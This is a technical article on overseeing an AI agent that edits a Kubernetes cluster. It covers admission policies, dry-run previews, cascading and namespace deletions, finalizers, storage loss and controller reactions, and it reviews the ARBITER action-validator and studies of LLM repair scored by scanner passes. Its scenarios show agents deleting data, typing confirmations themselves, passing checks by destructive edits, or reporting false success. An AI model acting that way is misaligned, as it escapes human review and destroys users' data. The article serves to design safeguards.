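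A team can apply such rules in two places. The cluster's own admission policies check the object that the API server assembles during the dry-run, and a separate program can check the manifest file beforehand.

### Three rules for the shop

Kubernetes has had a built-in object for admission rules, the ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, stable since version 1.30. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes it as an alternative to a webhook. The API server itself evaluates the rule, which is written as an expression in CEL (Common Expression Language). The policy holds the expression but has no effect without a second object, the binding, which sets where the policy applies and what happens when a change fails it.

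The shop's replica rule looks like this:

```
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: min-replicas
spec:
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
      apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      resources: ["deployments", "deployments/scale"]
  validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.replicas >= 2"
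    message: "Deployments in shop need at least 2 replicas"
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: min-replicas-shop
spec:
  policyName: min-replicas
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        kubernetes.io/metadata.name: shop
  validationActions: [Deny]
```

The API server treats a PATCH as an update, so the rule covers `kubectl apply`, `kubectl patch` and `kubectl set image`. The server checks the rule after it has merged the patch, filled in defaults and applied any webhook changes, so the rule also catches the case where the agent deletes the replica line and the count defaults to one.

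The entry "deployments/scale" is easy to forget. "kubectl scale" writes to that subresource, not to the Deployment itself. The worked example in Kubernetes' *Explore Validating and Mutating Admission Policies* has the same expression but lists only "deployments", and it leaves the reader to find out what "kubectl scale" does. The command gets past the rule in both the preview and the real run.

The second rule protects data. The shop's administrator puts the label "holds-data" on the orders-db StatefulSet and on its claims on storage, and writes a policy for the DELETE operation on those two types:

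```
expression: "!has(oldObject.metadata.labels) || !('holds-data' in oldObject.metadata.labels)"
```

A deletion submits no new object, so the variable "object" is null and the rule has to read the live object from "oldObject". A rule that reads "object" by mistake would raise an error on every deletion, and by default the API server would then reject them all, including harmless ones.

The third rule concerns the checkout Service, which finds its Pods by their labels. If the agent changes the selector to "checkout-web" while the Pods still carry the label "checkout", the Service sends traffic nowhere. But some teams change a selector on purpose, to switch traffic from one version to another, so a warning fits better than a denial. The policy compares the two versions of the Service on an update, and its binding sets the action to Warn:

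```
expression: "object.spec.selector == oldObject.spec.selector"
```

Teams that want more than the built-in policies often install Kyverno, an open-source policy engine that runs as a webhook. Its current rule type, described in Kyverno's *ValidatingPolicy*, uses the same language as the built-in policies, and the replica rule has the same expression in both. Many published examples still use an older type, ClusterPolicy, so an agent asked to write a rule may well produce the old format. Kyverno (2026) deprecated ClusterPolicy in August and scheduled its removal for version 1.20, which it expected in November.

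An older example in Kyverno's *Validate Rules* blocks everyone except holders of the cluster-admin role from deleting labelled objects. The exemption is sensible for people, but an agent working in an administrator's terminal would inherit it.

### What the agent and the reviewer see

Both kinds of rule run on dry-run requests. The API server evaluates its built-in policies at the usual point of admission. Kyverno declares that its webhooks have no side effects during a dry-run, so the API server calls them too. (The sideEffects field in the cluster's webhook configuration will confirm this for an installed version.)

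When the agent previews the one-replica manifest, the denial has this form:

```
deployments.apps "checkout" is forbidden: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
'min-replicas' with binding 'min-replicas-shop' denied request:
Deployments in shop need at least 2 replicas
```

The word "forbidden" also appears when RBAC refuses a request. An agent that reads only the start of the message may conclude that it lacks a permission and ask for it. The rule's author can help by stating the fix in the message, and Kyverno's denials also include the path of the field that failed.

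A denial also makes `kubectl diff` fail, so the reviewer sees which rule was broken but not the rest of the proposed change. Someone deciding whether to grant an exception would want to see both. The agent's tool can still compare the manifest directly with the live object, but that comparison won't show the effects of the merge or the webhooks.

For the Service, the dry-run succeeds and kubectl prints a warning above the usual line:

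```
Warning: Validation failed for ValidatingAdmissionPolicy 'service-selector'
with binding 'service-selector-shop': the selector of this Service changes
service/checkout configured (server dry run)
```

When a policy only warns, the exit code is 0. The warning is sent in an HTTP header, outside the returned object, according to *ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding* in the documentation for OKD, the community edition of OpenShift. kubectl writes the warning to standard error. A tool that captures only standard output or returns only the object will lose it, and the agent will see a plain success.

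If a change violates an audit-only rule, the API server returns the same response as for a change that passed, so the preview doesn't show the violation. The server records the failure in its audit log, if the cluster keeps one. Kyverno writes violations to a report object in the cluster, but a dry-run should leave no entry there, because writing one would be a side effect.

| Action | What the agent gets from a dry-run | What the reviewer sees | The real request |
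|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | An error with the rule's message | The message, but no diff | Fails |
| Warn | The object, and a warning beside it | The diff, and the warning if the tool kept it | Succeeds |
| Audit | The object | The diff only; the failure is in the audit log | Succeeds |

An administrator can try out the replica rule in Audit mode for a week, count the changes it would have blocked, and then switch the binding to Deny. The agent's previews are no safer during that week than they were before.

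Switching to Deny doesn't change objects that already break the rule, but it can block later updates to them. If the shop had an old Deployment with a single replica, the built-in policy above would reject any update that left it at one, even if the update only changed the image. The agent might then raise the count to get its image through, which could do harm if the program must run as a single copy. Kyverno's older policy type by default allows such updates if the object already broke the rule.

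### Rules applied to files

Kyverno also has a command-line program that applies its policies to files. The agent can run it without cluster access, and a team can run it on every pull request. It can also check the shop-test manifest, which the dry-run can't, because a file check doesn't need the namespace to exist.

But the program judges the file as written, before the API server has merged it or filled in defaults, and often that isn't enough:

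| Rule | On the file | In the dry-run |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 replicas | Works if the file sets a number | Works on the final number |
| No deletion of labelled data | A deletion may involve no file | Works |
| Warn on a changed selector | Needs the live Service to compare with | Works |

For example, a manifest that omits the replica count fails a check for "at least 2" under Kyverno's older pattern rules. The same manifest should fail if the API server would set the count to 1, but pass if the autoscaler owns the field and its value of 3 would stay.

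Schema checks, another kind of file check, test whether field names and types match the Kubernetes specification. They catch a misspelled field quickly but don't assess whether one replica is enough.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

An allow verdict looks the same whether a rule examined the change and found nothing wrong or no rule examined it at all. Several ordinary faults can leave a change unexamined. Someone may have deleted the binding, or the binding may select namespaces by a label that any namespace administrator can remove. (The name label in the shop's binding is protected.) If a rule takes its limit from a separate parameter object, the change passes when that object is missing and the binding is set to "Allow". According to Kubernetes' *ValidatingAdmissionPolicy*, a change also passes if the rule's expression raises an error and its failure policy is "Ignore".

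At the start of a session, the agent's tool can test whether the policy is being enforced by sending a dry-run that should be denied, such as one that sets checkout to one replica. If the request isn't denied, the tool can stop.

Even a working rule judges one request at a time. The agent could remove the "holds-data" label from orders-db and then delete the StatefulSet, and neither request would break a rule. Another rule that compares the old and new labels on updates would close that gap. When a request deletes the whole shop namespace, the rules check only the Namespace object. The data rule as written doesn't cover that type, so it allows the request even though the namespace contains orders-db.

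A rule is also limited to the data available to it. A built-in policy can read the old and new object, the request's attributes (including whether it is a dry run, so a rule could admit only dry runs from the agent), the namespace, its parameters and the caller's permissions. So the selector rule can detect that the selector changed, but not whether any Pod matches the new one. Kyverno's rules can look up other objects. An example in the 1.14 edition of Kyverno's *ValidatingPolicy* searches a namespace for a Deployment with more than three replicas, and a similar search could check whether any Deployment's Pods carry the labels in the new selector.

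Some research on automated repair nevertheless counts a pass as a success. Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, tested six language models on 10,000 configuration files containing 13,495 distinct security misconfigurations, such as containers with needless privileges. A repair succeeded if the new file matched the official schemas and triggered no rule in three scanners, Datree, Snyk and kube-score. GPT-5.4 did best:

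| What GPT-5.4 had to work with | Repairs that passed | New misconfigurations |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty file | 44.38% | 391 |
| The file and the type of fault | 89.90% | 519 |
| The same, with a description of the fault | 90.62% | 392 |
| The same, with Kubecurity | 98.60% | 79 |

(The abstract gives lower best figures, 89.06% and 98.50%, which belong to GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek R1. For the other five models, the counts of new misconfigurations in the first and third experiments are identical, which looks like a copying error, so those two rows deserve little weight.)

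Kubecurity, a program that doesn't itself use a language model, checks files against the schemas before and after the language model works on them. It fills in required fields, converts values of the wrong type, and removes invalid or obsolete sections. The jump to 98.60% is good evidence that fixed checks repair a model's formal mistakes, but much weaker evidence that the repaired applications would run. Removing a section can delete a setting the application needs. If one of two containers in a Pod triggered a rule, a model could delete that container and the result would count as a success. Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee runtime safety or unchanged behaviour.

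Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, measured the gap between patches that pass checks and patches that work. The test cluster imitates a healthcare company, with 36 Deployments and 31 deliberate misconfigurations. For 25 of these, the correct repair depends on facts about the running cluster, such as which service calls which. Four models tried each repair twice, once with only the scanner's finding and the current manifest, and once with facts from the cluster added.

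The models got 11 of 99 such repairs right without those facts and 78 of 100 with them. The 88 failures without the facts were standard fixes that satisfied the scanner but missed the dependency. Typical examples were a network policy that blocked traffic the application needed and a reference to a Secret that didn't exist. The system sends its patches through a server-side dry-run, but this doesn't help because the API server accepts a Deployment that refers to a missing Secret.

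The scoring compares each patch with a known correct value instead of running it, so it may mark some working patches as wrong. The cluster is also artificial, and Shaikh chose the share of faults that depend on it. Still, a rule requiring a network policy for every application in the shop would pass a policy that cuts checkout off from orders-db.

### ARBITER, a list of permitted actions

Admission rules list what an agent may not do, so a harmful change that nobody foresaw gets through. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) instead limits the model to proposing one of four actions. A fixed program decides whether the action goes ahead, and the model cannot change the cluster itself.

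ARBITER repairs applications that respond too slowly. When response times exceed a target, it sends a planner a short summary of the symptom, CPU load, Pod placement, recent changes and available actions. The planner can be a language model or a set of fixed rules. It returns one action as structured data that includes what the action applies to, its expected effect, the planner's confidence and the condition for undoing the action.

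| Action | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| scale_out | Adds replicas to a Deployment | 1 replica |
| resize_cpu | Raises a Deployment's CPU allowance | 0.1 CPU |
| deschedule_one | Evicts a Pod, so that a replacement can start elsewhere | 1 Pod |
| rollback_canary | Restores a Deployment's earlier image | No added capacity |

The validator first checks the proposal's form, the type of action and the limits, and compares the target with a list of protected ones. A proposal with low confidence needs approval. Just before execution, a second set of checks uses the cluster's current state. These cover the namespace's remaining quota, how many Pods may be down at once, how many repairs are under way and any maintenance window the operator has set. For slow requests that cross several services, a further check rejects a model's proposal to scale or resize the service where the delay appeared if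 the traces point to another one.

After a scale_out or resize_cpu, ARBITER monitors whether the Pods stay ready and restores the old settings if they don't. It has no such monitor for the other two actions.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia replayed 78 recorded model outputs through the validator. It allowed 77 and denied one, which requested three replicas when the limit was one. They also wrote 11 adversarial inputs, including a "delete_namespace" action, a "kubectl_exec" action, a request for 99 replicas and malformed data. The system stopped all 11. The sample is small, but the result follows from the design, since the system has no code to carry out an action that isn't on the list.

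The 77 allowed outputs are weaker evidence of whether the model chose well. Some of the 78 came from earlier drafts of the prompt, one of which left out the explanation of deschedule_one. In a case where a busy neighbour was slowing a Pod, all three models chose eviction, the better repair, only after the researchers added that explanation. The validator denied only one of the 78 outputs, so it must have allowed most of the weaker answers.

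In a live test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right service in all five runs, and the repairs went through. However, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 4.39 seconds in the median run, compared with 3.12 seconds with an ordinary autoscaler that never touched the faulty service. Habibi and Leon-Garcia attribute the slower result to the time the model takes to answer.

No person reviewed the plans in the experiments. ARBITER creates each plan as pending approval, and the test harness approved every plan that passed the validator so that the runs would be repeatable. The experiments therefore tested the validator, not whether a human reviewer would have caught a poor choice.

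This safety limits what the agent can do. An agent behind ARBITER can't delete the shop namespace or orders-db, but it also can't release version 2.5 of checkout or open the metrics port. To allow releases, the shop would have to add an action with its own limits, such as which Deployments it covers and which registry the image may come from. As with any admission rule, somebody would have to think of those limits in advance.

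## What a deletion preview leaves out

An agent with delete permissions can preview the removal of the whole shop with one command:

```
$ kubectl delete namespace shop --dry-run=server
namespace "shop" deleted (server dry run)
```

The preview of a namespace deletion names the namespace but none of the objects inside it. With an apply, the agent could add "-o yaml" to see the full object. For deletions, the 1.37 edition of Kubernetes' *kubectl delete* documentation mentions only "-o name", which prints even less than the default output.

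The dry-run output is accurate but incomplete. A real deletion prints the same line without the last three words, because the API server's reply covers only the object named in the request. When a user deletes a Deployment in the default way, the reply is a short status record with the Deployment's name, type and UID, as Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows. Controllers delete the Deployment's ReplicaSets and Pods afterwards.

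### From a Deployment to its Pods

Deleting the checkout Deployment also stops its three Pods, although the Deployment doesn't list them. Each Pod has an owner reference to the ReplicaSet that created it, and the ReplicaSet has one to the Deployment. A controller called the garbage collector deletes objects whose owners no longer exist. Once the Deployment is gone, the garbage collector removes the ReplicaSets and then the Pods, a process called cascading deletion. The Service and the autoscaler have no owner reference to the Deployment, so they stay.

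The "--cascade" option offers three modes, which Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes:

| Mode | The Deployment | Its ReplicaSets and Pods |
|---|---|---|
| background (the default) | Goes at once | The garbage collector deletes them afterwards |
| foreground | Stays visible, marked for deletion, until its dependents have gone | The garbage collector deletes them first |
| orphan | Goes | They keep running without an owner |

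kubectl prints the same line in all three modes. With "orphan", customers notice nothing, and with the default they lose the checkout page within seconds. A reviewer can tell the two apart only by reading the command. If the agent uses a custom tool that sets the mode in its code, the reviewer may not be able to tell at all.

In background mode, kubectl returns once the Deployment is deleted, but its Pods may still be running. An agent that checks immediately may conclude that the deletion failed and try a more forceful command.

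Owner references can also cause Kubernetes to delete an object that nobody asked it to delete. Suppose the agent copies a Secret from shop to shop-test by printing it, changing the namespace and applying the result. If the printed text included an owner reference, the copy refers to an owner that doesn't exist in shop-test. The garbage collector can then delete the copy, even though a dry-run of the copy would have succeeded.

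### Finalizers delay a deletion

A finalizer is an entry in an object's metadata that makes the API server wait for clean-up before removing the object. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* describes the sequence. When the API server receives a request to delete such an object, it sets the object's deletionTimestamp field to the current time and replies with status code 202, "Accepted". The object stays in the cluster, usually with the status "Terminating", while each responsible controller does its clean-up and removes its own finalizer, in no fixed order. When no finalizers are left, the API server removes the object from etcd.

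Once an object's deletion timestamp is set, nobody can cancel the deletion, because the API server won't clear the timestamp. It also won't accept new finalizers, which Kubernetes maintainer Tim Hockin described in a 2021 discussion as "deletion delayers". A reviewer who spots a mistake five seconds after approving a namespace's deletion may still see the namespace in the list, but can't stop the deletion.

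Kubernetes' *Using Finalizers to Control Deletion* (2021) warns that an object may persist after a user thinks it is gone. The guide *Kubernetes namespace stuck in Terminating* describes a namespace that kubectl reports as deleted but that stays in Terminating for hours, sometimes days. The cause is almost always a finalizer that no controller is removing.

An agent asked to fix this may propose clearing the finalizer by hand. The dry-run of that patch succeeds, and its diff shows little more than one removed line, but applying the patch skips whatever clean-up the deletion was waiting for. The Kubernetes documentation advises against removing a finalizer by hand unless someone understands its purpose and has done the clean-up another way.

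Force-deleting a stuck Pod is also risky. With `--force`, the API server removes the Pod's record without waiting for its processes to stop. The StatefulSet controller could then start a second `orders-db-0` while the first is still writing, and the kubectl reference warns that this can corrupt data.

### What goes with the namespace

When the agent deletes the shop namespace, ownership doesn't decide what goes. Everything inside the namespace does:

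1. The API server marks the Namespace object for deletion. From then on it rejects new objects in that namespace, so controllers can't replace what disappears.
2. The namespace controller deletes all the Pods and waits for them to stop.
3. It deletes everything else, in no fixed order.
4. Objects with finalizers stay until their clean-up is complete.
5. Once the namespace is empty, the controller removes the namespace's own finalizer, and the API server removes the Namespace object.

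Kubernetes' *KEP-5080* (2024) introduced the rule that deleting a namespace removes its Pods first, and this became stable in version 1.34. Before that, the order was partly random, so a Pod could keep running after the network policy protecting it was deleted.

The engineers at the shop wrote manifests for four objects in this namespace. Kubernetes created most of the others:

| Objects | Number | Created by |
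|---|---|---|
| Deployment, autoscaler, Service, StatefulSet | 4 | The shop's engineers |
| Pods | 5 | Controllers, from the two Pod templates |
| ReplicaSets, one current and one from the previous release | 2 | The Deployment controller |
| Claims on storage | 2 | The StatefulSet controller |
| EndpointSlice, the list of Pod addresses behind the Service | 1 | A controller |
| ControllerRevision, a saved copy of the StatefulSet's template | 1 | The StatefulSet controller |
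| Default service account | 1 | Kubernetes, in every namespace |
| ConfigMap with the cluster's root certificate | 1 | Kubernetes, in every namespace |

So the one-line preview covers at least 17 objects, and Kubernetes created 13 of them without a manifest. Any Secrets, roles and service accounts that the shop keeps there would also be deleted. If those include shop-agent and its role, the agent couldn't help with the repair.

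The shop's admission rule against deleting labelled data doesn't cover Namespace objects, so the dry-run succeeds. In the real run, the namespace controller sends its own delete requests, which also pass through admission. The controller stops all five Pods and removes the checkout Deployment, which takes the shop offline, but the API server denies its requests to delete orders-db and the claims. The rule keeps the database's disks safe but leaves the namespace stuck in Terminating, where it can't accept new objects. KEP-5080 acknowledges a similar case, in which a policy hangs a namespace's deletion because the object that holds the policy's parameters was deleted first.

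A better rule would also cover the type "namespaces", and the shop namespace itself would carry the "holds-data" label. The API server would then deny the deletion request before anything stopped, and the dry-run would fail with the rule's message.

### The database and its disks

The most dangerous pair of commands for the shop is this one:

```
kubectl delete statefulset orders-db -n shop
kubectl delete namespace shop
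```

Both deletions stop the database, and a dry run of either prints one line. The first leaves the data intact by default, but the second can destroy it permanently.

A PersistentVolumeClaim (a claim, for short) is an object in a namespace that requests storage. A PersistentVolume represents the actual disk and doesn't belong to any namespace. Each orders-db Pod has its own claim and volume.

Deleting a StatefulSet doesn't delete its volumes, according to Kubernetes' guide to StatefulSets. The volume claims remain, and if an engineer recreates the StatefulSet orders-db from its manifest, Kubernetes matches the new Pods to their old claims by name, so they start with the old data. Deleting the namespace removes the claims along with everything else, and whether the data survives then depends on each volume's reclaim policy. Kubernetes removes both the volume object and the disk behind it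 under the "Delete" policy, as its *Persistent Volumes* page explains, but keeps the disk under "Retain".

Volumes that Kubernetes creates on request get their reclaim policy from a StorageClass, an object that describes a type of storage. The default policy is "Delete", so deleting the namespace destroys both disks unless somebody at the shop changed it.

A setting on the StatefulSet can remove the difference between the two commands. Kubernetes' *KEP-1847* describes a field, persistentVolumeClaimRetentionPolicy, whose "whenDeleted" entry can be set to "Delete" so that deleting the StatefulSet also deletes its claims. This suits a test database that should be cleaned up automatically, but an agent could easily copy the setting into a production manifest.

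| Deletion | Settings | Claims | Disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| StatefulSet | Defaults | Stay | Stay |
| StatefulSet | whenDeleted: Delete, reclaim policy Delete | Go | Destroyed |
| Namespace | Reclaim policy Delete | Go | Destroyed |
| Namespace | Reclaim policy Retain | Go | Stay, but need manual work |

In the last case, Kubernetes marks each volume as released but won't give it to a new claim, because it still contains the previous user's data. An administrator has to create a new PersistentVolume that points to the same disk, which is tedious but far better than restoring from a backup. An agent with a good reason to delete the namespace should therefore propose switching both volumes to "Retain" first. That change is a small patch, and its diff shows exactly what it does.

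Deleting a volume by mistake can also do more damage than it used to. Before version 1.33, if someone deleted a PersistentVolume before its claim, Kubernetes ignored the reclaim policy and left the disk behind. Now the "Delete" policy applies in either order, according to Kubernetes. This avoids paying for forgotten disks, but those disks also protected data from accidental deletion. One user reported meaning to delete every claim in a namespace with "kubectl delete --all pvc" but typing "pv" instead. Volumes don't belong to namespaces, so the command deleted every volume in the cluster.

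### Deleting a type

A custom resource definition (CRD) adds a new type of object to a cluster. Deleting the definition deletes every object of that type, in all namespaces.

Suppose the company runs a backup tool that adds a type called BackupSchedule, and each of 20 namespaces contains one of these schedules. The agent has to remove the tool from the shop. It finds the type's definition among the tool's installation files and proposes to delete it. The dry-run prints one line with the definition's name. The real run also deletes all 20 schedules, 19 of which belong to other teams. Those teams' databases keep running without backups, and nobody may notice until someone needs a backup.

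Listing the shop namespace wouldn't reveal this, because the definition isn't in it. Checking owner references wouldn't either, because the schedules have none pointing to their definition. The only way to find the schedules is to list that type across the whole cluster.

This also limits the advice to prefer "kubectl delete -f", because a tool's installation file often contains its CRDs and a Namespace. An agent that previews the deletion sees one line per object, and the two or three lines with large consequences look like the rest.

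### When a rejected edit leads to a deletion

An agent may propose a deletion because a dry-run worked properly. After the API server rejects a change to the `checkout` Deployment's immutable selector, the obvious next proposal is to delete the Deployment and recreate it from the new manifest.

Under that plan, the dry-run of the deletion succeeds, but the dry-run of the new manifest fails with the same error as before because the old Deployment still exists. If the new manifest has another fault, such as an image from a registry that the company forbids, the agent won't find out until checkout has been deleted.

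Giving the new Deployment a different name avoids this. The agent can run a full dry-run of "checkout-web", create it beside the old Deployment, point the autoscaler and the Service at it, and delete the old one once the new Pods are serving customers. If the name has to stay the same, deleting with "--cascade=orphan" keeps the three old Pods running while the new Deployment starts. Somebody then has to delete the old ReplicaSet by hand, because the new selector doesn't match it.

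With storage, the same habit can destroy data. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to move orders-db to a faster type of disk. The agent edits the storage class on a claim, and the API server rejects the edit because that field is immutable. If the agent deletes the claim in order to recreate it, the following happens:

1. The API server marks the claim for deletion, but a finalizer protects claims that a Pod is using, so the claim stays.
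2. The database keeps working, and the engineer sees no harm.
3. Days later, somebody restarts the Pod. The claim is no longer in use, so Kubernetes removes it, and under the "Delete" policy the disk goes too.
4. The StatefulSet controller creates a new claim with an empty disk.

The preview for all this was one line, and even the real command appeared to do nothing. The safe way is to copy the data to a new volume first. It makes sense for the agent to stop and report any immutable-field error, since the next step is a choice between downtime, extra work and risk to data.

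Both "kubectl replace --force" and "kubectl apply --force" can delete an object and create it again. A tool that asks for approval only when a command contains the word "delete" would miss them. An admission rule on the DELETE operation would catch them, because the API server still receives a delete request.

### What kubectl's maintainers discussed and built

People make these mistakes too. Zaneski (2021), in *[RFC] Protecting users of kubectl delete*, wrote on behalf of the group that maintains kubectl that stories of accidental deletion seemed to be getting more common. One example was "kubectl delete namespace prod-backup", which a hasty tab completion can produce. The main proposal was to require confirmation for any deletion with "--all" or "--all-namespaces", phased in over three releases, or about a year, with warnings and a ten-second pause in the meantime. Deleting a single namespace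 uses neither option, so Zaneski's example would still have run without confirmation.

Most of the objections concerned scripts that already relied on the command. Hockin thought six to nine releases would be more realistic and suggested slowing the old commands down instead of breaking them. Jordan Liggitt argued that kubectl's core options should stay compatible if at all possible. Daniel Smith proposed asking for confirmation only when kubectl runs in a terminal, and Benjamin Elder replied that some automated build services imitate a terminal. The shell tools of some AI agents do the same, so kubectl can't reliably detect whether a person is present.

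Others wanted protection on the server. Brendan Burns suggested an annotation that would make kubectl ask first, or a lock that would block the deletion. Smith and Hockin asked what would happen to a locked object if somebody deleted its namespace. Kubernetes has no transactions, so it couldn't undo the deletions already made, and Hockin expected "a never-ending series of bug reports". The shop's data rule would also leave its namespace partly deleted.

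Siyu Wang pointed to OpenKruise, an open-source extension whose webhook protects namespaces, workloads and CRDs from cascading deletion. This kind of protection is more useful for an agent because it also covers tools that call the API without kubectl.

The maintainers set aside the server-side ideas in favor of confirmation. Kubernetes' *KEP-3895* (2023) added an "--interactive" ("-i") option, which became stable in version 1.30. kubectl lists what it is about to delete and continues only if the user types "y". It then deletes only objects whose UIDs were on the list, so it won't delete a new object that appears while the user is deciding.

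The option has three weaknesses as a check on an agent:

- **It is off by default.** The maintainers ruled out changing this, for the sake of compatibility. A user can turn it on in kubectl's preferences file, but an environment variable disables that file.
- **The list covers only the objects that the command selects.** The proposal's example lists two Deployments and none of their Pods. For the shop namespace, the list would have one entry.
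- **Cancelling returns exit code 0, the same as success.** An agent that reads only the exit code would believe that the deletion went ahead.

An agent with a terminal could also type the "y" itself, so the option is most useful when an engineer runs the agent's proposed command by hand.

A smaller improvement came from a request in the kubectl issue tracker, number 1621, in July 2024. At the time, a dry-run printed a line such as:

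```
deployment.apps "myapp" deleted (server dry run)
```

kubectl's deletion preview didn't include the namespace, so the previews for deleting checkout from the shop namespace and deleting its copy from shop-test were identical. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending June 22, 2025* (2025) lists a change that adds the namespace. If the agent uses a recent version of kubectl, a reviewer can now see when the agent is about to delete the wrong checkout.

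### An inventory to attach to the preview

A server-side dry-run of a deletion is still worth doing because it runs the permission and admission checks. It does not list what would be deleted, but the agent's tool can build that list from ordinary read requests.

First, the tool lists everything in the namespace. The command most people know, "kubectl get all", covers only some types. For the shop it would print 11 of the 17 objects and leave out both storage claims. A complete list has to ask the API server for every type:

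```
kubectl api-resources --verbs=list --namespaced -o name |
  xargs -n 1 kubectl get -n shop --ignore-not-found --show-kind
```

Secrets would also appear in this list, and permission to list them includes permission to read their values. A custom tool can keep passwords out of the agent's transcript by requesting only each object's metadata, which includes its name, labels, owner references and finalizers. Kubernetes provides this option for nearly all its built-in types.

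If the target is a single object, the tool then looks for its dependents. Owner references point from a dependent to its owner, so the tool has to read all the objects and trace the references backwards. For the checkout Deployment, it finds the ReplicaSets that refer to the Deployment's UID, then the Pods that refer to those ReplicaSets. An object with several owners survives while any of them exists, so the tool should count it only if all of them would be deleted. If the target is cluster-wide, its dependents may be in any namespace. If it is a CRD, the tool lists every object of that type.

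Next, the tool reads the storage settings. For each claim that would go, it looks up the volume and its reclaim policy:

```
kubectl get pv -o custom-columns=\
NAME:.metadata.name,CLAIM:.spec.claimRef.name,POLICY:.spec.persistentVolumeReclaimPolicy
```

Reading a volume's reclaim policy needs a cluster-wide read permission that shop-agent may not have, because volumes are outside any namespace. If the lookup fails, the inventory should list the policy as "unknown", since leaving the line out would make the deletion look safe. For a StatefulSet, the tool should also read the "whenDeleted" setting.

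Finally, it attaches the result to the dry-run output. For the shop namespace, that could look like this:

```
namespace "shop" deleted (server dry run)

Objects that would go: 17
  4 from manifests: Deployment checkout, autoscaler checkout,
    Service checkout, StatefulSet orders-db
  13 created by Kubernetes: 5 Pods, 2 ReplicaSets, 2 claims, 4 others

Storage
  data-orders-db-0  100Gi  reclaim policy Delete: DISK DESTROYED
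  data-orders-db-1  100Gi  reclaim policy Delete: DISK DESTROYED

Finalizers
  kubernetes.io/pvc-protection on both claims
```

Ordinary code should produce this list, because the model may summarise the claims as "associated resources" and leave out the two most important lines. When the namespace is large, the storage lines should also come near the top, because a reviewer is unlikely to read 400 object names.

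### What the inventory misses

The inventory covers only the types that the tool can list. If shop-agent has no permission for a type, or if the extension API server that handles it is down, its objects are missing, so the tool should print every type that it failed to read. After somebody installs or deletes a CRD, kubectl's cached list of types can also be out of date (for up to six hours after a deletion). Running `kubectl api-resources` refreshes the list.

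Many dependencies in a cluster are plain names in a field, and owner references don't record them. Suppose the webhook that rewrites image addresses runs in a namespace called "security-tools". An inventory of that namespace would list a Deployment, a Service and a few Pods, but it wouldn't show that the API server calls this Service whenever anyone in the company creates a Deployment. If the webhook's failure policy is to reject requests when the webhook doesn't respond, deleting the namespace would block new Deployments across the cluster. A tool can search webhook configurations for the namespace's name, but no general search finds every such reference. For example, an application in another namespace might have checkout's address in its own settings file.

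The inventory also can't show how important the data is. A 100 GiB disk looks the same whether it contains this year's orders or data from a forgotten test, and Kubernetes has no record of whether a recent backup exists outside the cluster. If the organization has a backup system that the agent's tool can query, the tool could report the date of the latest backup.

The inventory lists finalizers only by name. An entry such as "example.com/cleanup" shows that some controller will act before the object is removed, but the action is defined in that controller's code and may delete records in a system that Kubernetes doesn't manage.

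## Reactions of controllers and effects outside the cluster

An inventory of a deletion can at least list the objects that would be removed, but many other changes do their damage when a controller reacts to an edit. A dry-run can't trigger that reaction because it doesn't store the change, so controllers never see it. The Knative project confirms that its own controllers don't reconcile during a dry-run, which means they don't compare the object with the cluster and act on the difference.

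So someone has to predict how controllers will react to a change. *Monitoring Cascading Changes of Resources in the Kubernetes Control Plane* (2023) points out that predicting which objects an edit will affect requires knowing the logic of the controllers involved. *Distributed Tracing for Cascading Changes of Objects in the Kubernetes Control Plane* (2024) proposes an identifier in each object's metadata that would link a change to the later changes it causes. This would help an engineer trace a chain of events afterwards, but only through controllers whose developers had added the tracing code.

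The next four edits all pass a dry-run, and the diff for each is only a line or two long.

### A Service that finds no Pods

Suppose the agent renames a label in the checkout Service:

```
   selector:
-    app: checkout
+    app: checkout-web
```

The controller that maintains the list of Pod addresses behind the Service looks for Pods labelled "checkout-web", finds none and empties the list. Within seconds, new connections to checkout fail. The three Pods are still running and ready, and the Deployment's status shows three of three replicas ready, so an agent that checks its work with "kubectl get pods" will report success.

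A diff that only adds a line can also leave a Service with no Pods to send traffic to. A Service sends traffic only to Pods that have every label in its selector, so adding `tier: web` to the selector stops traffic to Pods that lack that label. The agent's tool can catch this mistake, whether a label was changed or added, with one extra read request. It takes the selector from the dry-run result, counts the ready Pods that match it, and puts a warning above the diff if the count is zero.

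### A replica count that doesn't last

```
-  replicas: 3
+  replicas: 1
```

In a cluster without the shop's two-replica rule, this edit stops two of the three checkout Pods. The autoscaler, which checks the count every 15 seconds by default, then raises it back to the minimum of three. If a new checkout Pod takes 40 seconds to become ready, a single Pod handles all purchases for up to about a minute and may fail under heavy load.

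An agent that checks again two minutes later finds three replicas instead of the one it requested. If it concludes that its change failed and reapplies the manifest, it stops two more Pods.

The diff that sets the count to zero differs from the other by one digit, but the result is very different. The autoscaler stops scaling when the count is zero, so checkout stays at zero and the shop stays offline until somebody raises the number.

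### An image that the cluster can't download

```
-      - image: mirror.example.com/checkout:2.4
+      - image: mirror.example.com/checkout:2.51
```

If version 2.51 doesn't exist, the rollout stalls with the three old Pods still serving customers, as in the Kubernetes guide's example of a mistyped version. By default, the Deployment's status shows after ten minutes that the rollout has stopped making progress. Kubernetes doesn't go back to version 2.4 by itself.

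The same mistake on orders-db is worse. A StatefulSet gives each Pod a fixed name, so its controller has to remove the old orders-db-1 before it can create the new one. The new Pod can't start, which leaves the database with one copy. Restoring the old image in the manifest may not be enough, because with the default settings the controller waits for the stuck Pod to become ready. In that case, somebody has to delete the Pod by hand.

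An image that downloads successfully can also trigger an unwanted reaction from a controller. Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested ARBITER, which can roll back an image, on a faulty release that used a lot of CPU. An ordinary autoscaler would respond to the high CPU use by adding Pods that run the same faulty version.

### An edit that replaces machines in the cloud

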